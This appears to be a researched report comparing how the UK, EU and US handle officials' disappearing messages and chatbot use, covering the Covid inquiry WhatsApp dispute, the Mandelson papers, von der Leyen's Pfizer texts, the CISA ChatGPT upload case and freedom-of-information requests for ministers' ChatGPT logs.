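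Two campaign groups, All the Citizens and Good Law Project, tried to close that gap in court. They argued that ministers were breaking the Public Records Act 1958 by using apps that delete messages automatically, and breaking the government's own policies by working through private accounts. The High Court ruled against them in April 2022. It held that the 1958 act requires arrangements for choosing which records to preserve permanently, but does not require officials to keep everything until someone makes that choice. It also held that outsiders could not enforce the internal policies. The Court of Appeal dismissed Good Law Project's appeal that December. Officials cannot choose to preserve a message that has already been deleted, so under the ruling the 1958 act does little to prevent the loss of records in chat apps.

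In July 2022 the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, reported that ministers and staff at the health department had used private email and messaging apps extensively during the pandemic, without adequate controls to keep records or protect data. He reprimanded the department and called for a government-wide review, which ministers did not set up until 2026.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, issued new guidance in March 2023 on what it calls non-corporate communication channels, such as WhatsApp, text messages and private email. The guidance tells staff to prefer official systems and bars Secret and Top Secret material from these channels. Anyone who sends or receives significant government information on one must copy it to an official system. Disappearing messages are allowed as long as they do not interfere with record-keeping. Users decide for themselves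 which messages are significant, often in seconds, and nobody can check that decision once the messages have disappeared.

The Cabinet Office was due to review the guidance by the end of 2025 but missed the deadline. In a May 2026 debate, reported in Hansard's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), a peer asked why. Baroness Anderson, the government's spokesperson, said she expected a review to come before the House imminently.

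### The Covid-19 Inquiry's demand

In May 2021, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a public inquiry into the pandemic. On April 28, 2023, its chair, the former judge Baroness Hallett, ordered the Cabinet Office to hand over WhatsApp messages from the devices of Johnson and his adviser Henry Cook. She wanted messages from January 2020 to February 2022 in groups about the pandemic and in chats with listed people, along with Johnson's diaries and 24 notebooks. Cook told the court that he was involved in the dispute only because he had finished his draft witness statement before other advisers.

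The Cabinet Office had already supplied Cook's messages with passages blacked out. It considered about a third of the material "unambiguously irrelevant", including messages about one foreign state's incursions into another. It asked Hallett to withdraw the order and gave her complete copies of Cook's messages to support its case, but did not accept that she had the power to demand them. When she upheld the order, it asked the High Court to overturn it. Johnson sided with Hallett and offered to give her everything.

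The government lost on July 6 in the High Court's *Cabinet Off v Chair of UK Covid 19 Inquiry* (2023). Its lawyers had argued that Hallett could demand only documents that "relate to a matter in question at the inquiry", so an order certain to sweep in irrelevant messages was unlawful. The judges replied that an inquiry has to follow leads and may "fish" for documents, which will always bring in some that are irrelevant. The Inquiries Act 2005 also gives the holder another remedy, which works as follows:

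1. The holder tells the chair that it would be unreasonable to have to produce a particular document, for example because it is irrelevant.
2. The chair will usually look at the document before deciding, and must return it if it is irrelevant.
3. If the chair finds it relevant, the holder can still refuse, at the risk of prosecution, and ask the chair to refer the question to the High Court.
4. The High Court hears evidence and decides for itself.

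The Cabinet Office's mistakes show why the holder of messages should not be the first to decide which are relevant. It redacted a discussion between Johnson and his advisers about how police enforced Covid rules at protests after Sarah Everard's murder, and later accepted that the discussion was relevant. Hallett also thought some of the redacted messages about relations with the Scottish government were relevant.

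Anyone who refuses an order without a reasonable excuse can be jailed for up to 51 weeks, though only the chair can start a prosecution. The Pentagon's inspector general had much weaker powers when Pete Hegseth's office refused to hand over his phone. But a minister has to set up the inquiry and write its terms of reference, so a government can avoid these powers by not holding an inquiry.

### Lost messages and what the others revealed

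Hallett could not obtain every message, because some no longer existed. Johnson had stopped using his old phone in May 2021, after it emerged that his number had been online for years. When technicians later gained access to it, about 5,000 messages from late January to early June 2020 were missing, a period that includes the first lockdown. A technical report suggested that someone might have reset the phone. Johnson said he did not know why the messages had gone and denied deleting them. Rishi Sunak, who was chancellor during the pandemic, said he had changed phones several times without backing up his messages.

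Martin Reynolds, who ran Johnson's private office, turned on disappearing messages in one group a month before Johnson announced the inquiry, according to the Irish Examiner's *UK government unsure if deleted Peter Mandelson WhatsApp messages can be retrieved*. He told the inquiry that he could not remember why, but may have been worried about leaks.

The surviving messages contain remarks that official minutes would probably have left out. In October 2020, as scientists pressed for new restrictions, Johnson wrote to his aides that the median age of people dying of Covid was above life expectancy and that "I no longer buy all this nhs overwhelmed stuff". He announced a second national lockdown about two weeks later. That autumn Simon Case, the head of the civil service, complained to colleagues that Johnson changed direction every day and "cannot lead".

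Johnson said he made remarks like these to test the arguments, and a message written in irritation is poor evidence of what someone finally decided. But several of his closest aides described the same indecision at the time, which is harder to dismiss. Political Quarterly also noted the sexist language and officials' desperation about Johnson's ability to do his job. Hallett's report on political decision-making, published in November 2025, found a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of government.

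Deletion was more systematic in Scotland. Nicola Sturgeon, first minister during the pandemic, had deleted her WhatsApp messages. She told the inquiry that she had not used the app to make decisions, and agreed that people used it to share views in language they might not have used elsewhere. Jason Leitch, the national clinical director, had told colleagues that deleting WhatsApp messages was a "pre-bed ritual". Ken Thomson, a senior civil servant, reminded members of a group chat that freedom of information law covered it and that they should know where the "clear chat" button was.

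That is unusually direct evidence that at least one official saw deletion as a way around disclosure, though under Scottish policy at the time, staff were also meant to delete messages after recording the important points on the official system. After an outside review, Deputy First Minister Kate Forbes announced in December 2024 that ministers and staff would no longer use WhatsApp or similar apps for government business. The ban, which took effect in 2025, removes the need to judge each message, but it depends on people having an official tool that is nearly as quick, and it does little about ministers' use of private phones.

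### Messages about Peter Mandelson's appointment

The British government did not ban WhatsApp, and in 2026 it again had to explain missing messages. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had appointed Peter Mandelson ambassador to Washington and sacked him in September 2025 over his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In February 2026, emails released in the United States suggested that Mandelson had passed internal government information to Epstein in 2009.

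On February 4, MPs passed a humble address, a formal request to the king that the House of Commons can use to require ministers to produce papers. It covered all electronic communications between Mandelson and ministers in the six months before his appointment and throughout his time as ambassador. The government published papers in March, June and November. By June, responding to the address had cost the Cabinet Office more than £1 million.

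The Cabinet Office's *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons* (2026) describes how the search worked. Departments told ministers, senior advisers and top officials to search their own work and personal devices. The most senior civil servant in each department had to confirm that it had taken reasonable steps. Officials, not ministers, decided what to publish and what to black out, with advice from an independent barrister. These checks covered only what people handed in. No outsider searched the phones, so nobody could verify that a minister who reported finding nothing had searched thoroughly.

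Hansard's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* records an opposition complaint that overstates the delay in asking for messages on private channels. The complaint was that nobody asked for them until March 13, five weeks after the vote. But the Cabinet Office had told departments soon after the vote to keep everything relevant, and on February 23 it asked for all electronic communications. The March 13 request was for any further private messages. However, a general instruction to keep material would not stop an app from deleting messages automatically if someone had forgotten to turn off its timer.

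| Person | What happened to the messages |
|---|---|
| Keir Starmer, prime minister | His office confirmed that he used disappearing messages, and few from him appear in the June papers |
| Darren Jones, the minister answering for the search | He no longer had his WhatsApp exchanges with Mandelson |
| Peter Kyle, former technology secretary | He appears to have handed in no WhatsApp messages, according to the opposition |
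| Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's chief of staff | Someone stole his phone |
| Peter Mandelson | He declined to hand over anything from his personal phone |

Kyle's case is odd because a journalist had already used freedom of information law to get his ChatGPT history. In McSweeney's case, the government also failed to keep a substantive report on the theft, according to Relight My FOIA's *The hunt for the missing FOI “centre of excellence”* (2026).

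Jones told MPs on June 1 that some messages were gone because people had changed phones or turned on disappearing messages "for reasonable and permitted reasons". He added that his own exchanges with Mandelson had not involved government business, according to Hansard's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* (2026). Hansard's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) records an MP asking two days later who had decided that. Under the guidance, Jones presumably decided it himself. His view may excuse the deletion, but the messages still fell within the MPs' request, which covered all communications with ministers, whether or not they concerned government business.

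Some of Jones's messages then appeared in the press. When peers raised this on June 9, the government replied that Jones had twice told MPs about the exchanges and would have handed them over if he still had them, according to Hansard's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* (2026). This reply answers the charge that he hid the messages, but it also confirms that journalists had obtained some that the government's own search could not.

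The November papers show how hard it is to separate gossip from government business. On September 5, 2025, the day Starmer reshuffled his cabinet, Mandelson asked McSweeney on WhatsApp whether he was moving Kyle and suggested putting Jones in charge of the technology department (Self, 2026, *Mandelson lobbied Morgan McSweeney on cabinet reshuffle*). The job went to Liz Kendall. A serving ambassador was advising the prime minister's chief of staff on who should run a department, though the exchange could also be called party chatter. Jones had said in June that the government had published everything it had except what the police wanted held back. Either the police had asked the government to hold back these messages, or someone found them later.

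On July 2 Jones appointed Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a computer scientist and former national security science adviser, to review the use of private channels across government. The UK government's *Terms of Reference for an Independent Review* ask him to examine auto-deletion, security threats, discipline and the official alternatives, and to report in early 2027. They also refer to a "current lack of clarity" in the use of these channels, weeks after the government told peers that the guidance was clear. It would have been better for someone else to choose the reviewer, since Jones's own lost messages are an example of the problem.

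### Von der Leyen's messages to Pfizer

In April 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had exchanged texts and calls with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, while the EU was negotiating a large vaccine purchase. Its journalist Matina Stevi later requested the pair's texts from January 2021 to May 2022 under the EU's access to documents law. The Commission refused, saying that von der Leyen had not kept the messages and that they did not count as documents under the law, according to Cyprus Mail (2025).

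The EU's General Court annulled the refusal on May 14, 2025, in *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission*. When an institution says it has no document, the court presumes that it is telling the truth. The person asking can overturn that presumption with relevant and consistent evidence that the document existed, as the *New York Times* did with its interviews with von der Leyen and Bourla. The institution then has to explain plausibly why it cannot find the document.

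The Commission had not explained where or how it had looked for the texts, whether they had been deleted, manually or automatically, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones. Il Sole 24 Ore's *'Secret' text messages between von der Leyen and Pfizer CEO* reported that the judges found the Commission's answers rested on assumptions or on changing or imprecise information. The judges also held that an institution cannot make the right of access meaningless by failing to keep records of its work.

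According to Access Info (2025), the Commission's rules require staff to register only documents that contain "important information which is not short-lived" or that may need follow-up. The Commission had cited the lack of registration to explain why it did not have the texts. The court held that the Commission had not plausibly explained why messages about buying vaccines were unimportant. But the court did not decide that the Commission must register every text message, that von der Leyen had broken the law by not keeping hers, or that the texts still existed. It also did not order the Commission to release anything.

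The Commission did not appeal. In a new reply that summer, it told the newspaper that von der Leyen's chief of staff, Björn Seibert, had read the messages on her phone in 2021, after an earlier request from another journalist. He had concluded that they only arranged calls and did not need registering. She had since changed phones, and the messages had not moved to the new one. The court had asked for this kind of explanation, but it weakens the Commission's position, because Seibert knew that a journalist wanted the messages and saved no copy that anyone could later check.

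Later in 2025 a journalist asked for a message in which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had reportedly objected to a trade deal with South America. The Commission replied that von der Leyen's phone had deleted it automatically. A spokesperson defended disappearing messages, saying they protect against leaks and save space on the phone. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry. An institution that routinely uses automatic deletion can easily give a plausible explanation for why it no longer has a message, so the 2025 ruling will help future requesters only if the courts also examine whether the institution should have used automatic deletion.

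### The three systems compared

| Question | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a message is a record? | The official and the agency at first; the Archivist settles disputes | The official, under Cabinet Office guidance | Commission staff, under the registration rule |
| What must a body show when it says a message is gone? | That it made a reasonable search | That it probably does not hold the message | A plausible explanation, once there is evidence that the message existed |
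| Who can compel a search? | A judge in a freedom of information case; Congress, by subpoena | The Information Commissioner; the chair of a statutory inquiry | Nobody directly in an access case; the court can annul the refusal |

In all three systems, the person with the phone makes the first decision about their messages. The American definition of a record is the firmest because Congress wrote it into law and let an outside official make the final decision, but Marco Rubio held that position when his own messages were in dispute. In Britain, an inquiry chair can overrule a department on whether messages are relevant, but only if the messages still exist.

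The EU has the best rule on missing messages because it requires an institution to explain why they are gone. An American agency can usually satisfy a court just by describing a careful search. Under the EU ruling, Hegseth's department would have had to explain the timer and the delay before anyone copied his phone. But a newspaper that wins at the EU court in Luxembourg gets only a new decision from the same institution, and the *New York Times* waited three years for one.

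Britain's statutory inquiries have the strongest powers to compel a search. The humble address was much weaker because it bound only the government, and the Cabinet Office said it had no further way to search Mandelson's phone. An inquiry chair could have sent an order to Mandelson himself, who could have been imprisoned for refusing. American law provides similarly strong powers, but the Justice Department can decline to enforce them against members of the administration.

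### Does disclosure drive candid advice off the record?

Governments in all three systems argue that people will stop giving frank advice in writing if they expect it to be published. In 2023 the Cabinet Office warned that Hallett's demand would set a precedent that could inhibit ministers and officials (New Law Journal, 2023). An opinion article in PoliticsHome argued that ministers need to vent and that forcing them to disclose every WhatsApp message would be unwise.

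Some evidence suggests that disclosure changes where people write and how long they keep their messages. Thomson's reminder about the "clear chat" button links deletion directly to freedom of information. Days after the June release of the Mandelson papers, Cunliffe (2026) wrote in *Westminster's WhatsApp deletion drive* that the MPs among her contacts, including a minister, had turned on disappearing messages. But these were politicians gossiping with a journalist, not officials advising ministers. They may also have feared leaks more than disclosure laws. Weaker disclosure rules would not have prevented the leak of WhatsApp messages from Matt Hancock, the health secretary during the pandemic. He gave more than 100,000 of them to a journalist helping him with a book, and she passed them to the *Daily Telegraph*.

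There is much less evidence that disclosure makes advice worse. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London interviewed officials for a 2010 book on the Freedom of Information Act's early years, and found little sign that it had made advice less frank. In 2012 former ministers and officials told the House of Commons Justice Committee they were sure the act had this effect, but the committee could not conclude with any certainty that it did. Both studies came before ministers routinely used WhatsApp. The Covid messages also suggest that the act had little effect on frankness, since Case was very candid about Johnson 15 years after it came into force.

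Disclosure probably does more harm when the information is personal and people volunteer it. Jones (2026), in *Closing Statement on the Humble Address*, argued that people would stop answering security vetting questions honestly if the government published their answers. The chair of Parliament's intelligence committee agreed. This is a good reason to protect vetting interviews, but it does not apply to advice, because officials give advice as part of their job and a minister who receives none will make worse decisions.

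Tim Durrant of the Institute for Government, a think tank, makes a better case for leaving chats alone in *Using WhatsApp in government should come with clear responsibilities*. He points out that much of government has always happened in conversation, and calls speech "the original disappearing message". He thinks disappearing messages are acceptable if ministers base their decisions on detailed advice and officials properly record both. He found no evidence in the Mandelson papers that ministers had made policy over WhatsApp.

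The Mandelson papers do not clearly meet his condition. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the 1,500 pages released in June contained no written evidence of steps to reduce the security risks that vetting had found. Alex Burghart, for the opposition, complained that Starmer had left almost no record of his own part in the appointment. Jones could point to a note from Starmer's private secretary announcing the decision, but it does not give Starmer's reasons. The police may have some of the missing material. If they do not, the lost chats matter more than Durrant allows, because they may have been the only written account of the reasoning.

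Finkelstein can improve on this evidence because his terms of reference let him use surveys, interviews and observation. He could ask officials what they stopped writing down, when they stopped, and whether they were worried about requesters, leakers or foreign spies.

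## Government files uploaded to ChatGPT by the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency

When an official uploads a government file to a public chatbot, a private company receives a copy. The government still has its own copy, whereas deleting a message may destroy the only one. The best-known American case of such an upload involves Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2025. CISA's job includes protecting civilian federal networks from this kind of exposure.

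Gottumukkala was South Dakota's chief information officer while Kristi Noem was governor. Noem, by then Secretary of Homeland Security, made him CISA's deputy director, and he became acting director in May 2025. He had not held a cybersecurity leadership job before, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

That same month the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, abruptly cut off its staff's access to commercial AI tools. It suspected that some staff had been putting sensitive data into them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which cites Reuters. Soon after arriving at CISA, Gottumukkala asked for and got special permission to use ChatGPT. Over the summer he uploaded CISA contracting documents marked "for official use only", which set off automated security warnings.

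Politico first reported the story on January 27, 2026, citing four unnamed DHS officials. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarises their account in detail.

### Which parts of the story are confirmed

CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT. Its spokesperson, Marci McCarthy, said he had permission to use it "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". The agency blocks ChatGPT by default, and he had a temporary exception, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). In published remarks, McCarthy neither confirmed nor denied that he had uploaded the documents.

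| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gottumukkala used ChatGPT under a temporary exception | CISA, on the record | Confirmed |
| He asked for the exception himself | Three unnamed officials | Probable |
| He uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" | Unnamed officials | Probable |
| None of the documents was classified | Unnamed officials | Probable, and nobody has claimed otherwise |
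| He last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 | CISA | Disputed |
| Several alerts went off in the first week of August | One unnamed official | Disputed |
| The uploads did, or did not, cause harm | Nobody, publicly | Unknown |

Hansen pointed out in MeriTalk that accounts of the dates disagree. If Gottumukkala stopped uploading files in mid-July, the August alerts may have come from someone searching old network logs. If he was still uploading files in August, CISA's account is wrong and he may have kept using ChatGPT after his permission ended. DHS has not released the alert logs, which would settle the question.

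The number of files is also uncertain. Freestone (2026), in *CISA’s ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem*, reports at least four, but the Senate letter the article links to gives no number.

"For official use only" is an older label that "controlled unclassified information" (CUI) was meant to replace. Contracting documents with this label might contain a supplier's prices or describe the security products an agency is buying. Nobody has said publicly what the uploaded documents contained.

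It is also unclear whether Gottumukkala's permission covered the uploads. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote in *CISA Leadership's ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing* that he "was authorized to upload" the material, but CISA said only that he could use ChatGPT. Even the department's earlier, looser policy would not have allowed the uploads, because it let staff use ChatGPT and Claude only with publicly available information (Boyce, 2024, *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*).

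### How monitoring software notices an upload

Large organisations use data loss prevention software to watch for sensitive files leaving their networks. CISA has not said which product it uses or how it sets it up, but these products usually work in much the same way:

1. The employer installs its own security certificate on each work computer. This lets a checkpoint on the network decrypt traffic to a site such as ChatGPT, inspect it and encrypt it again. Some products inspect the file on the computer itself instead.
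2. The software searches the file for signs of sensitive content. These can be a phrase such as "for official use only", a pattern such as a Social Security number, or a match with a document the employer has already registered.
3. It then applies a rule, which may be to let the file through, log it, warn the user, alert the security team or block the upload.

Cisco, which sells such software, says its product can block uploads to ChatGPT and email the user an explanation. But many organisations set some rules only to raise an alert, because blocking also stops legitimate work. An exception for a senior official may also change a rule from "block" to "alert". An alert-only rule would explain how Gottumukkala could set off several warnings and still upload the documents, though CISA has not confirmed that it used one.

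By the time an alert arrives after an upload, OpenAI's servers already have a copy of the file. The security team cannot remove that copy because it controls only its own network. It can ask the user to delete the chat or ask OpenAI to delete the file, but then has to trust that OpenAI has done so.

The software also raises false alarms and misses real disclosures. A harmless training slide containing a flagged phrase can trigger an alert, so several alerts do not necessarily mean several sensitive files. A photograph of a page may get past a text search, and the software cannot detect a paragraph that an official retypes on a personal phone. CISA's monitoring did at least lead someone to ask questions within weeks. The Pentagon had no comparable warning when Pete Hegseth typed strike times into Signal on his own phone.

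### Where the files could have gone

ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* quotes Carl Wearn of Mimecast, an email security firm, as saying that once someone enters a document into a public AI model, "control is lost in seconds". Wearn is right that CISA could not retrieve the file, but his company sells protection against this problem, and losing control of a copy does not mean that a spy obtained it. TechRepublic's mention of ChatGPT's 800 million users also makes the danger sound greater than it was, because other users cannot open a file in someone else's account.

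The risk depends on the type of account, which CISA has not disclosed. Press reports describe a "public version" of ChatGPT, which suggests a consumer account, but McCarthy's reference to DHS controls could mean it was a business account with stricter terms.

| Route | What is known | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff read a file | OpenAI received the files in readable form, and some employees can view chats to investigate misuse | Possible, but no evidence that it happened |
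| A hacker steals a file | Nobody has reported a theft that included these files | Low, though a stolen password would be enough |
| A court obtains a file | A court order was making OpenAI keep deleted consumer chats at the time | Longer storage likely, disclosure unlikely |
| A later model learns from a file | OpenAI could train on consumer chats unless the user opted out | Training plausible, recovery of the text unlikely |

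The court order, from the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, is the best-documented of these problems. It ran from May to late September 2025, so it covered both mid-July and early August. If Gottumukkala had a consumer account, OpenAI would have had to keep his chats even if he deleted them as soon as the alerts went off. But the order was meant to preserve evidence, and there is no sign that anyone in the lawsuit has seen his files.

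Training on the files is harder to rule out but harder to exploit, because an outsider would need to know what to ask the model for. A foreign intelligence service would probably do better to steal the account password.

The damage was therefore probably small, unless the documents were much more sensitive than their label suggests. A more serious leak at CISA came to light in May 2026. A contractor's employee had reportedly kept agency passwords and cloud keys in a public folder named "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some of the keys kept working for 48 hours after the folder came down, according to press reports cited by Grassley (2026). Anyone could have found them and used them to get into CISA's systems. CISA said it had no indication that the leak had compromised sensitive data.

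In an Australian case in March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, which helps people rebuild after floods, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet held personal details of up to 3,000 people who had applied for help, and the authority did not tell the public until October. The contractor was much more junior than Gottumukkala, but the applicants probably had more to lose than CISA's suppliers.

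### The chatbots that staff could use instead

DHS already had a chatbot, DHSChat, for documents like Gottumukkala's. The department launched it in December 2024 for about 19,000 headquarters employees and for pilot users in ten of its agencies. TechRepublic reports that DHS set it up so that what users type stays on federal networks.

In June 2025, around the time Gottumukkala was using ChatGPT, the Coast Guard, which is also part of DHS, told its members to stop using commercial chatbots for work and to cancel any subscriptions. Murray (2025), in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, listed three government chatbots they could use instead. MyCG's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* compares them:

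| Chatbot | Owner | Sensitive information allowed | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHSChat | DHS | CUI without special designations, "for official use only" material, personal data, law enforcement and transport security information | Up to 20 |
| CamoGPT | Army | CUI and "for official use only" material | Uploads allowed |
| NIPRGPT | Air Force | CUI and "for official use only" material | Up to 20 |

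DHSChat accepted documents with the same label as Gottumukkala's and could summarise or rewrite them. The Coast Guard's guidance does not apply to CISA, and nobody has said whether he had a DHSChat account, but the acting head of a DHS agency could surely have got one. He may have found ChatGPT better, since companies usually offer new models to the public before governments approve them. That would be a reasonable complaint about DHSChat, but he could have tested ChatGPT on public documents.

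The Pentagon later reduced this problem by bringing commercial models into its own system. The Air Force's Personnel Center reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for controlled unclassified information (CUI), and has since added ChatGPT and Grok. Someone who prefers ChatGPT can now use it there without asking for an exception.

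### Exceptions for senior officials

There are good reasons to let some officials use a tool that is banned for everyone else. CISA advises other organisations on security, so some of its staff need to know how public chatbots behave. A strict ban can also push people to use their own phones, where nobody gets an alert. ITPro reported a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 49 percent of workers admitted to using AI tools at work without approval. BlackFog has a commercial interest in that figure, but even a much lower one would be a problem for a department that relies on a ban.

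McCarthy said that "some employees" had received the temporary exception, so Gottumukkala may not have had special treatment. But one of Politico's sources said that he had pressured CISA into giving him ChatGPT and had then "abused it". That is one anonymous official's opinion, and Gottumukkala had made enemies at the agency. Still, such pressure is hard to resist, because an agency's security staff work for its director and could lose their jobs for refusing him something they could easily refuse an analyst.

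Granting an exception also removes a safeguard without replacing it. While CISA blocked ChatGPT, employees did not need to know which documents were too sensitive to upload. Once it lifted the block for Gottumukkala, protecting those documents depended on his judgment and on alerts that might come too late. Freestone makes a similar point about companies, arguing that approving a tool does not govern everything people do with it.

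The Department of the Interior's (2026) policy deals with this better on paper. It covers all employees, contractors and affiliates who use generative AI in their work, and it links the use of sensitive data to how far the department trusts the system the tool runs on. Under such a rule, permission to use ChatGPT would not include permission to upload a contract. DHS's AI rules were incomplete when Gottumukkala arrived. Its inspector general had identified 20 areas for improvement a few months earlier, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

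An exception for an agency head would be safer if it came from the parent department, whose staff do not report to that person. The department would state in writing which information the official may enter and when the permission ends, and the software would keep blocking marked files. Gottumukkala could still have tried ChatGPT under these conditions.

### Grassley's questions and Gottumukkala's reassignment

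After the alerts, Gottumukkala reviewed the uploaded material with senior DHS officials, according to two of Politico's sources. The department's acting general counsel, Joseph Mazzara, and its chief information officer, Antoine McCord, helped assess the possible harm. Gottumukkala also met CISA's chief information officer, Bob Costello, and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss how to handle "for official use only" material. DHS policy calls for an investigation after such an exposure and a decision on whether to discipline anyone, with penalties ranging from retraining to the loss of a security clearance.

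On February 5, 2026, Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions (Grassley, 2026). He asked why Gottumukkala had wanted ChatGPT, what limits applied to his use and whether he had kept to them. Grassley also requested the uploaded documents and an unredacted copy of the review, and asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. The written approval and the list of files would answer most of these questions.

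Grassley set a deadline of February 19 for a reply. By December 2026, neither a reply nor the review's findings had become public. When he wrote to CISA in June about the GitHub leak, he mentioned his February letter but not an answer to it. He had also complained in March 2025 that CISA had failed to provide records about an earlier hack.

On February 26, a week after the deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala to its headquarters as director of strategic implementation. In Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026), a senior official praised him for "a remarkable job in a thankless task" and did not link the move to ChatGPT. The uploads may have contributed, but Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) also lists a failed counterintelligence polygraph and an attempt in January to reassign Costello among his troubles.

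Other political appointees had blocked that attempt. MeriTalk reported that Costello received new reassignment orders on February 26, hours before Gottumukkala's removal, and announced the following week that he was leaving CISA. Cybersecurity Dive says the two men had clashed, but no public evidence connects Costello's removal to the uploads. Even so, it may make other agencies' chief information officers more reluctant to refuse a director who asks for an exception.

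## Officials' chatbot conversations as public records

The public learned of Madhu Gottumukkala's uploads because unnamed officials talked to a reporter. People can also request officials' chatbot conversations directly from a government, and since early 2025 some have obtained them. Freedom of information law covers whatever a public body still has, while records law determines what it must keep. A public body can easily have prompt logs that it was not required to keep, and the public may still have a right to see them.

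### Peter Kyle's seven questions

In January 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told PoliticsHome that ChatGPT could be "a very good tutor" on subjects he struggled to understand. Chris Stokel-Walker, a journalist writing for *New Scientist*, sought Kyle's ChatGPT history.

Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), refused a request for the whole account. Officials explained in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) that the account mixed personal and official chats, and that separating them would take more than the 24 hours of work the law allows for. They accepted that the official chats were government information, however, and suggested asking for a plain text copy of what Kyle had typed and received as Secretary of State. A request in those words arrived the same day, and the department released the official chats a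 month later.

DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on and which had the most listeners. He asked twice what digital inclusion means and asked for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum. He also asked why small and medium businesses in Britain were so slow to adopt AI.

Only the business question resembles a request for policy advice. ChatGPT listed ten reasons, including a lack of government support, and suggested grants, training and awareness campaigns, without citing any sources or figures. The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Kyle's use of the tool "does not substitute comprehensive advice he routinely receives from officials". The log is consistent with the spokesperson's statement, but seven questions are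 few for someone who said he used ChatGPT often, and no outsider checked which chats the department had classed as personal.

The request succeeded partly because Kyle had talked about using ChatGPT for his job and the service had saved his chats. His use of a chatbot rather than a search engine also helped. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* reports that earlier requests for ministers' search histories failed on the ground that a search creates no new information. That argument is much harder to apply to a chatbot, which writes new text for each question.

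### Requests after Kyle's

Other people quickly tried the same approach with DSIT and did worse.

| Date of request (2025) | What the requester wanted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Four other ministers' official prompts to ChatGPT and similar systems | Held, but refused as too burdensome |
| March 17 | Ministers' ChatGPT conversations under government email accounts since December | Nothing held |
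| March 19 | All DSIT ministers' official ChatGPT conversations | Only Kyle had any |
| April 1 | All UK ministers' chatbot conversations | Refused on cost |

Two of these answers, published on the same day, seem to conflict. In one, a refusal, DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held the four ministers' prompts. In the other, DSIT (2025) said that no minister except Kyle had used ChatGPT officially. The four could have used a different AI system, but a clerical mistake seems more likely. In the refusal, DSIT suggested narrowing the request to an email with a particular subject line, which makes no sense for chatbot prompts. That suggestion would fit DSIT's *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025), a response to a request for internal emails about the *New Scientist* story. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that four ministers had a large store of chats.

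DSIT's *ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails* (2025) suggests that Kyle's account was not registered to a government address, unless all his official chats were from before December. The department released the chats anyway, so using a personal account did not prevent their disclosure.

Since then, requesters who named a minister have tended to be told that there is nothing to release. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used chatbots for ministerial business since September 2025. Both use them outside work, and Narayan has used ChatGPT for what he calls "core research". An AI minister's private research is hard to separate from his official work. The Scottish Government gave requesters a similar answer, relying on its ministers' word that they do not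 use such tools.

A requester can appeal when a public body says it holds no relevant records, but the regulator decides only whether that is probably true. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the Information Commissioner accepted on that standard that the Home Office held no information covered by a request about its use of ChatGPT.

### The logs from Washington State

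American cities have disclosed far more. Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs. He received thousands of pages, and Bellingham and Everett gave the fullest answers.

State law helped him because it covers any writing about the conduct of government that an agency prepares, owns, uses or retains. In 2015 a court applied it even to automatic logs of when an agency's computers went online, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide*. A prompt that an employee typed fits the law's definition more clearly than those logs do.

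Sanford (2025) reported in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* that most of the chats were mundane, with staff debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. But staff also had ChatGPT write documents that other people took for the work of officials. A three-sentence prompt produced the letter in which Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, urged a congressman to support a bill on police drones. An Everett employee used ChatGPT for large parts of a $7 million federal housing application, and for letters of support for local politicians and organisations to sign. The city submitted 23 letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's drafts.

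State guidance recommended labelling AI-generated documents, and Everett had given its staff similar advice in 2024. None of the documents Sanford reviewed had a label, so readers could learn about ChatGPT's role only from the logs.

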